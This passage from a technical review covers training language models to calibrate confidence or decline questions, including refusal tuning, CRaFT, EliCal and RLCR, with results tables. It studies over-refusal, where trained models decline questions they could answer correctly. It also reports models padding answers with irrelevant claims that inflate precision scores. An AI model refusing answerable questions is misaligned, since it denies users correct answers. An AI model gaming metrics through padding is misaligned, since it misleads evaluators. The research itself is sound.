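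These lessons also apply to rewards based on confidence. A model probably assigns high confidence to general statements about immigration law, so the padding would have scored high on confidence too. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses this with a separate checklist for each question, because counting supported claims doesn't distinguish central facts from trivial ones.

### Where results stand in 2026

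Recent methods have moved from ranking whole answers to teaching a model to estimate its confidence in each part. They mostly train that estimate with outside evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searches during reinforcement learning, but its reward still depends on the base model's verified knowledge.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims with a confidence for each. They built DPO pairs in which the claims were the same and only the confidences, and the reasoning about them, differed, so an answer couldn't be preferred for making easier claims. A later stage of reinforcement learning gave each correct claim 0.4 points and each incorrect one −0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. They left the confidence scores out of that stage because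 rewarding accuracy and calibration together had made the model highly confident in everything.

On FactBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the model's confidence did not separate true claims from false ones any better. AUROC slipped from 0.69 to 0.68, and ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189.

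Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, let the model explore freely in its reasoning, mark each step as reliable or unreliable, and then answer mainly from the reliable steps. The training labels came from web searches, and GPT-5 edited the original answers to remove or soften unreliable content. For Llama 3.1 8B, a score combining precision with the number of correct claims rose from 61.5 to 71.8. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the same kind of score reached 68.0. Training the model to abstain lowered the score to 24.2, because declining a whole question also loses the parts the model would have answered correctly.

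Such gains depend heavily on the test set-up. Besides repeating *FLAME*, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five factuality methods and compared them on two sets of short questions and two of longer ones. None substantially improved on the untrained model. One method, FAITH, estimates whether the model knows an answer by checking how much its sampled answers agree. It had the highest precision on biographies, but only because training on short answers had reduced a typical biography to three words, with 0.4 correct claims on average, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

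About two-fifths of the longer responses were also padded with true claims that didn't address the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision even more, by about 20 points, which was a bigger change than any training method had produced in models that still wrote full answers.

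The comparison doesn't rule out larger gains from full-scale training. Amatya and colleagues ran Chen's method for only 11% of the published number of steps and updated a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole model. They also didn't test the methods of Tian and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. The evidence for those methods still comes mainly from 7-billion-parameter models.

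## Teaching a model to decline questions its own samples get wrong

The answer to a short question usually makes a single claim, so a model can't drop the doubtful part and keep the rest. It has to guess, hedge or decline, and without special training it nearly always guesses. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, tested Llama 2 Chat 13B on 9,960 trivia questions. The model got about a quarter of them wrong and didn't decline any of those.

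Ordinary fine-tuning can encourage guessing. If the training set pairs a question the model can't answer with the correct answer, the model learns to reply confidently without knowing. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to 8,000 trivia questions, including about a quarter whose answers it probably didn't know. That copy correctly answered only 87.7% of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had all answered correctly. Copies that had learned to decline unknown questions scored about 96%.

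### Turning failed samples into "I don't know"

The basic version of their method works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question ten times at temperature 1.
2. The researchers compare the ten answers with the known one.
3. If at least one answer is right, the question counts as known, and the training target is one of the model's own correct answers.
4. If all ten are wrong, the question counts as unknown, and the target becomes "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."
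5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these targets.

Like Anthropic's labels for P(IK), these labels are based on whether the model's sampled answers are correct, but they are used to train the model's reply instead of a separate probability. Requiring more than one right answer in ten before a question counts as answerable makes the model decline more often, including on questions it could have answered.

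Yang and colleagues also tried two refinements. The confidence version starts each known answer with a phrase that reflects how many of the ten samples were right, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". The multi-sample version turns each question into ten training examples, keeping the right answers and replacing each wrong one with the apology. If only four of the ten samples are right, the apology is the most common target, so a model that gives its most probable reply will tend to decline. The effective threshold for answering is therefore closer to five right answers in ten than to one.

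Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, checked a single answer per question. In their main version, every training example keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" if the model had got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't, so the model isn't taught to withhold answers. A variant replaces the answers to questions the model got wrong with one of 16 phrases, some of which are false as statements about the world. Asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, a model trained this way replied that it was "impossible to know". That is false, because he is known to have died in Paris, whereas "I don't know" would have been true.

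The main version was scored by average precision, which is high when right answers get more confidence than wrong ones, but also rises when a model gets more answers right. On MMLU subjects left out of training, LLaMA 13B scored 0.77 with this version and 0.67 with ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, LLaMA 7B did slightly worse with this version than with ordinary fine-tuning.

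Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions without checking any answers. They sampled ten answers per question and marked as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers varied most. These labels worked better than the original ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU.

### What declining removes and what it loses

Yang and colleagues measure right and wrong refusals separately. Their *prudence score* is the share of questions the model declines after training, among those it failed before training and still doesn't answer correctly. Their *over-conservativeness score* is the share it now declines among questions it answered correctly before training.

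Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Training makes it decline 20 questions it used to get wrong and 8 it used to get right, and its other answers stay the same.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| After training | 52 | 20 | 28 |

Prudence is 20/40, or 50%, and over-conservativeness is 8/60, or about 13%. Accuracy on the questions the model answers rises from 60% to 72%, while the share of all questions it answers correctly falls from 60% to 52%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and declining scores 0, training changes the total by $20c - 8$ points, so the user benefits if a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

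The next table shows Yang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 Chat 13B on trivia questions from the same source as the training data.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Basic version | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multi-sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

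All three kinds of training produced more justified refusals than the prompt alone, with a smaller loss of accuracy. The confidence version lost almost no measured accuracy, even though the model declined about 8 of every 100 questions after previously answering them correctly (an over-conservativeness of 10.7%). Accuracy held up because the measure is lenient, counting any reply that contains the right answer, even next to an apology, and because training may have corrected some earlier mistakes.

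GPT-4 rated replies to 1,320 requests, including summaries, code and creative writing, as a test of general helpfulness. The average was 8.62 out of 10 before training, 8.61 for the confidence version and 8.56 for the multi-sample version. So learning to decline trivia did little damage to other skills, although the score for code fell from 6.1 to 5.7 in both versions. The test didn't measure how users feel about the refusals, because the requests were deliberately unlike factual questions.

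### Labels that go stale

The labels describe the model as it was before training, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. For example, the model may learn the expected form of an answer and begin to answer questions correctly that it used to get wrong. If the target for such a question is still "I don't know", training teaches the model to withhold an answer it could now give.

Zhang and colleagues' results with replaced answers suggest that this effect can be large. The pretrained LLaMA 13B got 41.5% of ParaRel test questions right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 66.5%. The version trained to decline answered only 44.0% of the questions, close to the share the pretrained model got right. It was right on 87% of those, or about 38% of all the questions. Therefore, on at least 22 of every 100 questions, it declined and the ordinarily fine-tuned model answered correctly.

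Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, looked for stale labels directly. They briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%, though this includes tiny increases that didn't make the answer right. On TriviaQA, where they measured accuracy by counting right answers among ten samples, the share was between 12% and 23%.

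### Declining by topic or format

A second problem is that similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model knows when Mozart was born but not when a minor composer of the period was. The two questions differ only in the name, and their targets are "1756" and "I don't know". To get both right, the model has to base its response on how well it knows each composer. It may be easier to learn to decline all questions about composers' birth years. Zhu and colleagues found many pairs of similar questions with opposite labels by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions.

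Their method, CRaFT, tries to fix both problems. It discards unknown questions on which the model improved during the trial run. Among the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers, so that the two groups are easier to tell apart. This also leaves out many questions on which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, so the model gets little training in declining them.

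Zhu and colleagues score a model with $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers before training, and $R'$ and $W'$ afterwards, as

$$R' - W' \cdot \frac{R}{W}$$

A model that declines at random scores 0 because it removes right and wrong answers in their original proportions. The earlier example, with 52 right answers and 20 wrong ones, scores $52 - 20 \times 1.5 = 22$. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after training on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was not used in training.

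| | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: score | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 |
| Prompt that permits declining | 53.9 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 38.6 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 | 38.1 | −21.8 | 21.0 | 48.5 | −11.7 |
| Standard refusal training | 45.4 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 25.6 | −0.1 |
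| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 0.4 |

On TriviaQA, standard refusal training removed 20 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 21 right ones, a much worse trade-off than in the example. Refusals don't explain the whole loss of right answers, since ordinary fine-tuning also lost 12. The training mix may have contributed too, because four-fifths of the examples were refusals, compared with about a quarter in Yang and colleagues' basic version.

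The model's habit of declining carried over to Natural Questions, where it declined 57% of the questions. But the mix of right and wrong answers among the rest was almost exactly what declining at random would have left. Telling the untrained model to admit ignorance worked better.

CRaFT's higher scores come from giving fewer wrong answers. It also gave fewer right answers than the standard method in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four question sets, so it didn't generally reduce over-refusal, if that means keeping more correct answers.

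A model can also tie refusal to the format of a question. After training on trivia, Yang and colleagues' confidence version almost never declined multiple-choice questions, with a prudence score of 2.6% on MMLU. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 trivia questions taught the multi-sample version to decline this kind of question, but not which ones to decline. Its prudence rose from 9.5% to 79%, while its over-conservativeness rose from 4% to 45% and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%.

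This makes some high refusal rates hard to interpret. R-Tuning's main version refused between 87% and 99% of questions with false premises, invented creatures or no known answer. Those tests included no answerable questions, so a model that declined anything unusual would have done just as well. Yang and colleagues' strictest test of ignorance has a similar weakness, because all 1,000 questions are about who wrote a given scientific paper.

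The order in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests and to admit ignorance can matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models on both, one after the other. Teaching models to refuse harmful requests first substantially reduced their general ability and the number of factual questions they answered correctly, while teaching them to admit ignorance first preserved both.

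### Learning confidence from agreement, then correcting it

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a confidence estimate and deciding separately when to decline. Training a good estimate normally requires many questions with known answers, but Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) reduced that number in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* with a two-stage method called EliCal.

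In the first stage, the model answers each question once at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. The training target is the share of the 20 samples that agree with the first answer, so this stage needs no reference answers. A small set of add-on weights and an output head learn to predict this share from the question alone. In the second stage, the same weights train on a much smaller set of questions, and the target becomes the share of samples that are correct. Both stages minimize the squared difference between prediction and target.

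The original model's weights stay frozen, so its answers don't have to change and the labels don't become outdated. The result is a number, and a developer still has to choose the threshold below which the assistant should decline or look something up.

To test the method, Ni and colleagues assembled HonestyBench from ten sets of factual questions. Five supply about 568,000 training questions and 38,000 test questions, and the other five supply 33,000 questions for testing only. The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

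| Confidence signal | Question sets used in training | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Training on 1,000 labelled questions only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal with 1,000 labelled questions | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Training on all 568,000 labelled questions | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With 1,000 labelled questions, EliCal got most of the benefit of using more than 500 times as many. It was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.05 on the familiar question sets and 0.06 on the others. Taking two samples per question in the first stage, instead of 20, gave almost the same final result.

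The labelled questions helped even where sample agreement was a weak signal. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, sample agreement had an AUROC of only 0.55. EliCal reached 0.82, compared with 0.76 for training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone.

The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B, where EliCal's AUROC was about 0.80 on both groups of question sets, compared with about 0.77 for plain sample agreement. EliCal still has a practical advantage, since it doesn't need repeated sampling when a user asks a question. The figure of 1,000 labels somewhat understates the labelled data used, because Ni and colleagues also used the labelled test questions from the familiar sets to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

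The unfamiliar question sets resemble the training sets, and most draw on Wikipedia. MMLU was a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. EliCal did better on MMLU than training on labels alone, even when that training used all 568,000 labels. Learning to predict agreement across many questions seems to carry over to a new format better than learning only from correct answers to familiar kinds of question.

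### Making a refusal useful

When a model can't answer a question, an honest explanation of what it lacks can help the user more than a bare apology. For example, an assistant without web access that is asked for today's share price can say that it has no live data and suggest where to find the price. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to do this in two stages, first teaching them to distinguish honest replies from dishonest ones and then making the honest replies more helpful. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) similarly trained models to explain why a question has no good answer.

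This is a good reply to the objection that declining is unhelpful, but it works best when the limitation is easy to describe. *HonestLLM* mostly dealt with things language models can't do, such as reading live data or sensing their surroundings. A model that can't recall a composer's birth year can suggest an encyclopedia, but the user will still have to look it up. Advice also doesn't make up for over-refusal, because a model that could have given the right year should have done so.

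### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions can't be answered by any model. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a dog and the owner asks how much to give, the right reply is to ask what the dog weighs. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with missing details, false premises, unknown answers and similar problems. They counted "I don't know", a caveat or a request for clarification as abstaining. Larger models were hardly any better. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

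Training on written reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. On questions they should have declined, a Llama version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, which is based on Qwen, abstained 24% less on average than the assistants they came from. They did worse even on maths and science, where they often invented information missing from the question and solved the resulting problem. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

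In Tülu 3's training, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happened because RLVR rewards only definite, checkable answers, which makes sense if "I don't know" gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong guess.

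The models may detect more uncertainty than their final answers show. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often didn't answer accordingly.

A system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly increasing the share of refusals that were mistaken. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix poor reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that some failures to abstain come from a habit of always answering. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when they varied its reasoning effort, so the size of the effect may differ in current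 systems.

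## Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence together

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and gives a wrong answer 0 however sure the model was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which keeps the reward for correct answers and adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. A model trained this way always answers and states how likely the answer is to be right, so it doesn't have to choose between answering and declining.

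### The reward and why it works

Each response has four parts: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

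$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The subtracted square is smallest at $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be right. If a model gives Canberra a 60% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 40%, its expected reward is 0.36 for answering "Canberra" with 60% confidence and 0.16 for answering "Sydney" with 40% confidence.

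The next table shows what an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

RLVR would give an average reward of 0.3 in every row. Some proper scoring rules don't preserve the incentive to give the most likely answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a deliberately wrong answer can get a higher reward than an honest attempt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also derives the RLCR reward from a rule for answering only above a confidence threshold.

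The proof describes the best possible model. It doesn't guarantee that a real model can estimate $p$, or that training will reach the optimum.

### Training with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with 32 responses per question. Most of the experiments use HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 questions. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and none for the rest, so the model often had to guess and could learn to detect when it was guessing.

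In one example, the models had to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas from paragraphs that only list films he appeared in. The RLVR model answered "American". The RLCR model answered "French", noted that the films were French and Italian but that nothing stated his nationality, and gave a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the word-for-word check used in training would mark even "French" wrong.

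The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs included and on six question sets that the models hadn't trained on, covering trivia, common sense, science and maths.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Unseen sets: accuracy | Unseen sets: AUROC | Unseen sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
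| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate in both settings, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. On HotpotQA, its ECE fell during training because the model got more answers right. On the unseen sets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The comparison puts RLVR at a slight disadvantage, because the model was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers obtained one by adding a one-sentence request for a number to the end of its output.

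RLCR lowers ECE and also raises AUROC, unlike most of the improvements that Leng and colleagues got by adjusting the reward in RLHF. The Brier score on HotpotQA also fell, from 0.37 to 0.21, so the model's confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence was most informative on questions with evidence removed, where RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08, compared with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.54 for RLVR. Accuracy on those questions was 44.4% for RLCR and 46.0% for RLVR, a difference well within the margin of error.

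*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS's announcement of the work, reports a 90% cut in calibration error, which matches the HotpotQA result. On the unseen sets, the average cut was about half, but results varied widely. RLCR's ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which it got only 12% right. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right, but its ECE was 0.30, much worse than RLVR's 0.09. RLVR tends to report near-certainty, which happened to suit an easy test, while RLCR's reported confidence was far too low.

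RLCR didn't make the model state fewer falsehoods. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLVR model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a different wrong person, wrote in its analysis that this person wasn't a well-known oceanographer, and gave a confidence of 25%. Users benefit from the lower confidence only if they see it and act on it. All the tests have short answers that a program or another model can check, so they don't show how RLCR affects explanations, advice or writing.

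### One model or two

A developer could instead leave the assistant unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the RLVR model's answer was right, given the question and the model's full solution. As the table shows, this classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it required training and running two large models.

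On maths, the classifier separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than RLCR did. The researchers trained new models on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and tested them on three sets of maths problems. RLVR got 72.9% right and RLCR 72.7%. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and both had an ECE of 0.10.

RLCR's advantage over the classifier was on unfamiliar tasks. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC stayed nearly the same on the unseen sets, while the classifier's fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The researchers suggest this may be because the model can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and judge the solution, because it reasons about its uncertainty in writing, and because its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its answers improve. Of these explanations, they separately tested only the written reasoning.

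The average token probability of the RLVR model's answer takes much less compute to obtain and also did well on the training task, HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. But it was badly overconfident, and its AUROC was only 0.60 on the unseen datasets and 0.52 on maths.

### The reward matters more than the analysis

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers tested the RLVR model with the analysis prompt and the RLCR model without it.

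| Training | Written analysis at test time | HotpotQA: ECE | Unseen sets: ECE | HotpotQA: tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Asking for an analysis helped both models a little, and the reward helped far more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model kept most of its calibration at less than half the length. But it had written analyses throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training without them would work as well.

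The analyses contain some useful information. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from the RLCR model's output, including its analysis but not its confidence, than from the RLVR model's output. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either, presumably because it could detect the same weaknesses from the solution alone.

### A warm-up that damaged other tasks

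On maths, the analyses were generic and rarely mentioned particular steps of the solution. The researchers therefore tried a supervised warm-up before RLCR. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write a critical analysis of each of 500 solutions from the pretrained model, then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the results.

The warm-up raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. But accuracy on five unseen question sets outside maths was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone, 52.5% for RLVR and 47.8% before any training. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer, as if every question were a maths problem. The researchers found this error by reading its responses, having first suspected that fine-tuning had made it forget things. Adding an instruction to avoid the error raised accuracy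 to 49.8%.

So most of the loss came from a bad formatting habit, which is easier to fix than lost knowledge. A user who didn't know about the problem would still have received the wrong answers.

### Choosing among several answers

Stated confidence can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. In a *confidence-weighted* majority vote, each answer counts in proportion to its stated confidence. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" three times at 0.3 and "Canberra" twice, at 0.7 and 0.6. Canberra wins the weighted vote by 1.3 to 0.9, although Sydney would win an ordinary vote by three to two.

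Averaged over seven question sets, the weighted vote was more accurate than an ordinary vote or taking the answer with the highest confidence. It was also more accurate than votes weighted by the probability of the generated text. The researchers report these results only in a chart. They also had the model write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the confidences. This improved the Brier score only slightly because the model usually gave similar confidences each time.

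Weighting by confidence works less well if the model is also confident in the alternatives. When only one answer can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. A model might give "Canberra" a confidence of 0.8 in one response and "Sydney" 0.7 in the next, and a user who saw only one response couldn't tell that the two were inconsistent. With RLCR, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar tasks, though not as high as with RLVR.

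### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks they trained on, including when they repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. Other groups have since rerun RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence together inevitably causes a conflict. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports losses of very different sizes on three models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss. The table compares their results on maths. The tests differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

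| Experiment | Model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
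| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Calibration improved every time. Accuracy usually fell by two points or less, but it fell by more than seven on the Llama model. Ma and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, though this test has only 30 problems. Their RLVR model averaged 60.4% when it wasn't asked to state its confidence, so asking for a number may itself have lowered accuracy.

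A loss of accuracy can be consistent with the proof for RLCR that the most likely answer always earns the highest expected reward. The proof concerns the end point of training, and Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the steps that lead there. An overconfident model can improve its calibration by lowering the confidence it states for each answer. But the reward applies to the whole response, so training can also lower average confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer, and those tend to be the correct ones. Ma and colleagues prove that for an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on correct answers, the update that improves calibration points partly against the one that improves accuracy.

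The shape of the reward may also contribute. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under RLVR, either improvement adds 0.10. RLCR therefore rewards a calibrated model less for improving on problems it rarely solves.

Ma and colleagues' solution, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward for accurate confidence only to the confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.13. When they combined the rewards again, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.26.

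Training confidence separately doesn't always work better, however. Damani and colleagues tried training a finished RLVR model with a reward that affected only its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that RLVR may make it harder for a model to learn about its own uncertainty afterwards. But Wang and colleagues tested another method that trains confidence after RLVR and got an AUROC close to RLCR's.

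### When confidence barely moves

A model can only learn from the confidences it actually states. Wang and colleagues sampled responses to maths problems from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They then show why this is hard to unlearn. In a simplified model of training, the push towards or away from a particular confidence value is

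$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states that value, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $\bar{u}$ is the average reward. If the model says "30%" in one response out of a hundred, the push towards "30%" is only about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the model said it half the time and kept its other confidences in the same proportions, even if 30% is exactly right.

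Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, because the model mostly moved its stated confidence among a few high values. From an easier to a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Over 437 updates with a similar reward, a Qwen3-14B model's average confidence on trivia stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned those runs only lightly.

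Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model gave confidence scores across the whole range. It may have helped that the model was pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant, and that two-thirds of its training questions lacked evidence. Their result with Qwen3-8B was weaker, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23 on HotpotQA.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a different supervised warm-up, CalibSFT. The model writes 50 responses to each training question, and the target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% were right, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one, so the targets still average 0.4 across the 50. The researchers then draw equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model gets used to stating low confidences as well as high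 ones. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the confidence, so it doesn't learn to imitate bad reasoning.

With this warm-up, RLCR's AUROC on maths rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09. On eight unfamiliar question sets, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Accuracy rose by almost two points in both settings, so a warm-up doesn't have to cause the damage that Damani and colleagues saw.

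### Several answers, each with a confidence

A single answer with a low confidence doesn't give the user any alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to responses that contain $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

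In one of their examples, a model suggests three diagnoses for a feverish, underweight patient who is coughing up blood: tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.3 each. If tuberculosis and pneumonia were both accepted diagnoses, the reward would be $2 - (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3$, or about 1.69.

They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once and compared it with an RLCR model that answered three separate times. In the table, "First answer" is the accuracy of a single answer. For the new method, this is the answer it lists first.

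| | Correct answers per set: three separate responses | Correct answers per set: one response | First answer: separate | First answer: one response | Tokens: separate | Tokens: one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% | 1,378 | 510 |
| HotpotQA with evidence removed | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% | 1,782 | 622 |
| Short Python programs | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% | 518 | 251 |

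Listing alternatives produced more correct answers with less than half the text. In diagnosis, though, the first suggestion was right much less often. A doctor who wants possibilities to check might accept that, but someone who reads only the first suggestion would be worse off.

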